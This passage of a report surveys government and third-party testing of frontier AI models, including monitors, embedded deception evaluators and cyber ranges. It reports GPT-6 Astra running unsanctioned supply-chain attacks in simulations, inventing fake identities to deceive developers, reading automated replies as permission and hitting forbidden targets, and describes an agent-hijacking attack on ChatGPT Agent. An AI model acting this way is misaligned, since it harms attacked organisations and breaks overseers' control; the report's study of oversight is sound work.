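- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The check on internal use is especially valuable because it relies on records of real work, so nobody has to build a convincing simulation. It can still miss anything the company didn't record, and employees may use a model very differently from customers.

Company monitors need an outside check too. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the systems breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from that attack, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different attack. METR will assess whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise dangerous behaviour, and will separately look for behaviour that OpenAI's tests have missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that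 METR's work will focus on OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training than outsiders can, but argues that outside specialists can build expertise in detecting deception and use it at several companies. These specialists can also read confidential material and publish only their conclusion, which the public has more reason to believe than the company's word alone.

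### Why keep the release test?

Embedded evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Apollo may interview only employees OpenAI has selected, and OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

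Apollo says OpenAI may not withhold evidence just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which is a useful protection, though readers still won't see the evidence.

Evaluators may also have other business with the company they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

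A release test run by a national body avoids some of these problems. The body chooses the tasks, can set the same ones for every company, and can publish scores without relying on what employees are allowed to say. It can also test the product with the safeguards that customers will get, which may not exist while the model is in training. Release is a sensible time to check those safeguards because the public can't misuse the product before having access to it, even if it is too late to prevent harm inside the company.

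A test result won't stay accurate indefinitely. UK AISI suggests retesting a system after significant changes, such as new tools, a longer context or fine-tuning for a particular field. It also suggests testing during training when a model surpasses the previous best on general tests of ability. That would catch some dangerous models before release, though a model can be dangerous without being the most capable.

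A national body could also check its own predictions. Before release, it would write down how often it expects a certain failure, such as a false report of success, in ordinary use. A few months later, it would compare that prediction with a random sample of real trials, reviewed under privacy rules that the provider and its customers accept. If the prediction was 2% and 50 of 1,000 sampled trials contained a false report, the 95% interval for the rate in use would run from about 3.8% to 6.5%. The body would know that its test had underestimated the failure rate, and could look for the difference between the test and the product that caused the error.

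## Which governments test AI models now, and how?

The United States and the United Kingdom regularly test the most capable AI models, often before release, but both rely on the developers' consent. The European Union can demand access to a model, though no test made under that power appears to be public as of December 2026. Singapore has mostly published advice on how to test whole systems.

### American tests by agreement

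CAISI is the American government's main contact with AI companies on testing. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

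NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that companies had not yet released. The agreements cover tests before and after release and allow tests in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests.

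CAISI has no legal power to require these tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so a company could presumably withhold a model or leave. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. According to UK AISI, the two institutes assessed one such model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

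CAISI has tested at least one finished product as well as models. In July 2025, its experts looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped them learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

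At first, CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other parts of the product blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gives an AI system instructions that it mistakes for legitimate ones. The combined attack worked about half the time. Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the attack depended on flaws in the surrounding software. This account comes from OpenAI, which made the product and says that such work led to security improvements, so it is probably one of the more flattering cases.

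CAISI discloses much less about most of its other work. NIST's announcement gives a total of 40 evaluations but doesn't list the models, the number of trials or the budgets, so outsiders can't tell from it how often CAISI repeats a test or how closely it holds conditions fixed.

### A classified standard for cyber ability

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, creates a second American programme. A small group of national security agencies builds classified tests of advanced cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model meets the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". These are chosen organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model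 early to prepare their defences.

The NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If the classified tests use a harness that discards a model's reasoning, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and only the people who built the tests could notice.

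The Federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and trained staff. The Federation concedes that this extra step would take time and resources, but expects the burden to be manageable.

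This would be a clear improvement, though the centres would not be fully independent because they already work for some of the agencies whose tests they would check. The Federation counts this existing work as an advantage, but an assessor that depends on an agency for future contracts may hesitate to embarrass it. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

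Londoño (2026) raises a second objection, to secrecy, in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He relies on an Axios report of 4 August that the White House would not publish its updated testing framework. According to that report, the public won't learn which companies the government has invited, who the trusted partners are or what criteria the testers use.

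Londoño argues that people will suspect favouritism when a model passes and political punishment when one fails. They would have no way to check either suspicion. He also asks whether a company would still be liable for harm if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway.

Governments have good reason to keep part of such a test secret. A published cyber test could give attackers working methods, as Londoño accepts. It could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without having the ability it tests. According to UK AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends openness about a test's purpose and method, along with "selective disclosure", which means withholding sensitive material such as cyber datasets for these two reasons.

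Neither reason justifies hiding the whole framework. The government could keep the tasks and transcripts classified and still publish the definition of a covered model, the number of trials, the budgets and the margin of error. Publishing those details would tell an attacker very little. But even a secret test can lead a company to fix a flaw before release, though it gives the public no reason to trust the result. Londoño therefore goes too far when he says that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none.

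### Hidden data and published rules

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) also keeps its test material hidden but is much more open about how it works. NIST announced the programme on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the first tests are for vision-language models, which process both images and text. These tests cover quantum science, genomics and video analysis for public safety.

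Researchers can contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST will run leading models on them. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data with the same scoring. NIST plans four phases and will accept only a few outside models and tasks in the first.

Of the American programmes, AITE comes closest to the first part of the proposal, fixed conditions. Because its test data is hidden, developers also can't tune their models to the questions, as they can with public tests. This protection could weaken over time if providers run their models on their own servers during tests, because the questions would pass through those servers. NIST would need to ensure that providers didn't keep them for training.

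Participation is voluntary, and the programme doesn't yet cover systems that carry out long tasks with tools. NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing a score does not mean the government has approved a product.

NIST's guide to automated tests, AI 800-2, was apparently still a draft in July 2026, when the international network's guidance linked to the initial public draft. But the guide has had some influence abroad, because the network took three principles for designing tests from it: making results comparable, making the test resemble real use, and controlling costs.

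### How often did Astra attack?

UK AISI is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it works with companies under voluntary agreements. It began building its testing team in November 2023 and within a year had tested several models before their release, according to an early account from AISI. It publishes far more about its methods and results than CAISI, and its test of GPT-6 Astra shows how measuring a rate over many runs can be useful.

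In the summer of 2026, models from several companies attacked real organisations during cyber tests. UK AISI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real computer. They also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

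In a supply-chain attack, an intruder plants harmful code in software that other people later install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

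The strength of this comparison depends on the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% intervals would then run from 18% to 43% for Astra and from 2% to 17% for Sol, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap (p ≈ 0.006). Sol and GPT-5.5 would be much harder to tell apart, since a difference of 3 attacks to 0 in 48 runs each could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). More runs would narrow the intervals, but runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so the uncertainty about other scenarios is probably larger than these intervals.

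Unclear instructions may explain some of the attacks. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers then changed the instructions to restrict the test to a list of local targets. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

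OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in its safety report on the same model, Astra. The company says Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it stays closer to what its developers and users intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both findings can be right, because a model can behave better across everyday work and worse in one unusual kind of job. OpenAI drew its tasks from its employees' use of a coding product, while UK AISI chose situations that resembled past incidents. A firm that wants help with its invoicing program should give more weight to OpenAI's figure, provided an outsider can confirm it, and anyone about to run Astra in a cyber test should give more weight to UK AISI's.

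The 29.2% figure also does not estimate how often the public product attacks anyone, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. UK AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. From the transcripts and the earlier incidents, UK AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

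### A test with no planted way in

UK AISI's latest published test measures what models can do, unlike the Astra simulation, which measured how they tend to behave. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences. To succeed, a model had to recover the hash of an administrator's password in the research part of the network, which would give it control of the Windows computers there.

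GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, a difference this large between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.002). GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability is still somewhat uncertain, since the Wilson interval for its success rate extends down to 76%.

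UK AISI meant to make the models break into the outward-facing computers before they could reach internal services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once inside such a network, but weak evidence that they could get in. The next version will test both starting positions.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one built-in Windows protection was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual. But better harnesses, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

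Judging by the published costs, a national body could probably afford to repeat even long tests. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, which is probably far less than UK AISI spent designing the network over five months.

Time could be a tighter limit. Twelve runs of 42.6 hours each would take 21 days if testers ran them one after another. The American order allows 30 days, so nine would be left for everything else. Running them in parallel would solve this, but the developer would have to provide enough computing capacity.

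UK AISI had earlier said that it tested models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. For Zero Energy, it kept the filters off but cut the internet connection, having changed its security after the July incident. It also monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. If the models had no access to that monitoring, it is an example of the independent telemetry in the proposal's third part.

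UK AISI releases many of its tools as well as its results. One of them, optstop, continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough, according to the institute's blog. Optstop resembles the two-stage design with 2,000 trials described earlier, and its users need similar precautions against overlooking rare results.

### Europe's power to demand access

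The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of any tester here. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when it can't tell from a provider's documents whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

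A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American and British institutes have no comparable sanction. But the Commission's power is meant for investigations and does not require it to test every new model. No evaluation under Article 92 appears to be public so far.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets standards for the evaluations that providers run themselves. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code requires these evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a score reflects the ability being tested rather than a faulty task or shortcut. It is unknown whether the Commission would apply the same standards to its own tests.

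### Singapore, Australia and India

Singapore's work is most useful for the fourth part of the proposal, testing the whole system. Singapore AISI asks evaluators to copy the product's tools, filters and memory. It also explains how to decide whether a system is good enough when no general standard exists. It says evaluators should first list failures that are unacceptable even if the system does well overall, and require the company to fix and retest any that occur. For everything else, they can compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar products.

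A refund system might have to meet a strict standard for paying the right customer, but only be as polite as the current staff. Setting different standards is sensible, but a rule that allows no failures still needs a stated number of trials, because ten refunds without a mistake are weak evidence of reliability.

Singapore AISI also advises evaluators to score both the steps a system takes and the result. If a company requires a fixed procedure, the evaluator can check that the tool calls come in the right order. For an open-ended task, that check would fail a system that found another good way to do the work, so the evaluator should check milestones instead, such as whether the correct file has changed.

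Singapore has tried some of these ideas in a joint exercise with South Korea on systems that use tools, and it runs a programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox for testing real products. Singapore acknowledges that results for different systems are hard to compare because each test is built around one product's use. For example, a tester may learn a great deal about one bank's chatbot without being able to say whether another bank's is better.

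Australia has an AI Safety Institute, which agreed in May 2026 to work with UK AISI on good testing practice and to share research findings. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, passes on the international network's guidance, including its advice to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring method. Neither the agreement nor the guidance shows which models Australia itself tests.

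India is not one of the network's ten members, although the network published a post in February 2026 about India's upcoming AI Impact Summit. No detailed results from an Indian government test of a leading model appear to be public.

### What the international guidance covers

The network's guidance has no legal force, but it is the closest these governments have to a shared method. Its most useful idea is to treat scoring answers separately from generating them. To keep scoring comparable, the same graders should always apply the same criteria to every model. Whether every model should also get the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

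In the invoice test, for instance, every repaired program would have to pass the same check of leap-year invoices. A tester who wants to compare how two models respond to a particular prompt must give both models that prompt. The tester can give each model instructions that suit it if the aim is to find out whether either can do the repair at all.

With this freedom, testers might spend longer improving the prompt for one model than for another, or keep adjusting it until they get a high score by luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. Testers should also record which settings they tried and why they rejected them.

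Dividing the tasks this way protects against an inflated score but makes the final result less precise. With 100 tasks, five trials each and both variances at 0.10, as in the earlier examples, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If only 25 tasks are left for the final score, it rises to 6.9 points. The guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that testers with very many tasks can set aside a smaller share for tuning. A body with only 100 tasks would do better to develop its prompts on older, public tasks and keep all 100 for the score.

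The guidance recommends that testers keep the full logs of each run, including the model's interactions with its environment, and record the model version, the company serving the model and the exact version of the testing code. The serving company matters because two companies can get different results from the same downloadable model if they run it with different limits or numerical precision. The guidance suggests checking early results against published scores to catch a badly served model.

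The guidance leaves out tests of tool-using systems ("agentic evaluations"), tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, and the interpretation of results. Zero Energy is an agentic evaluation, and the Astra simulation tested both tool use and tendencies, so the only guidance the network has agreed on doesn't cover the British tests that have attracted the most attention.

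The omission is understandable in a first document, since question-answering tests are simpler and new evaluators are likely to start with them. The network's members also have some shared experience with harder tests. In July 2025, they published a joint exercise that tested tool-using systems for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security risks.

### How the programmes compare with the proposal

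In this table, "unknown" means the public evidence is inconclusive, and "advised" means an organisation recommends the practice but hasn't shown that it always follows it. The last column shows whether providers must supply standard measurements, including how much results depend on settings.

| Programme | Fixed conditions | Repeated trials | Independent telemetry | Whole system | Compulsory diagnostics |
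|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Unknown for most tests | Unknown for most tests | Reviews transcripts; independence unknown | Yes for ChatGPT Agent; otherwise unknown | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No; participation is voluntary |
| AITE (US) | Yes: same hidden data and scoring | Unknown | Unknown | Not at first; it tests models | No |
| UK AISI | Partly; it publishes many conditions | Yes | Partly; it has monitored network traffic and models' actions | Partly; it tests models with tools, often without safeguards | No |
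| European Commission | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly; some providers must run evaluations, but not standard tests of sensitivity to settings |
| Singapore AISI | Advised: match real use | Unknown | Log review advised, but not independence | Advised | No |
| International network | Advised for scoring; depends on purpose for generation | Advised | Full logs advised, but not independence | Agentic tests excluded | No |
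| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
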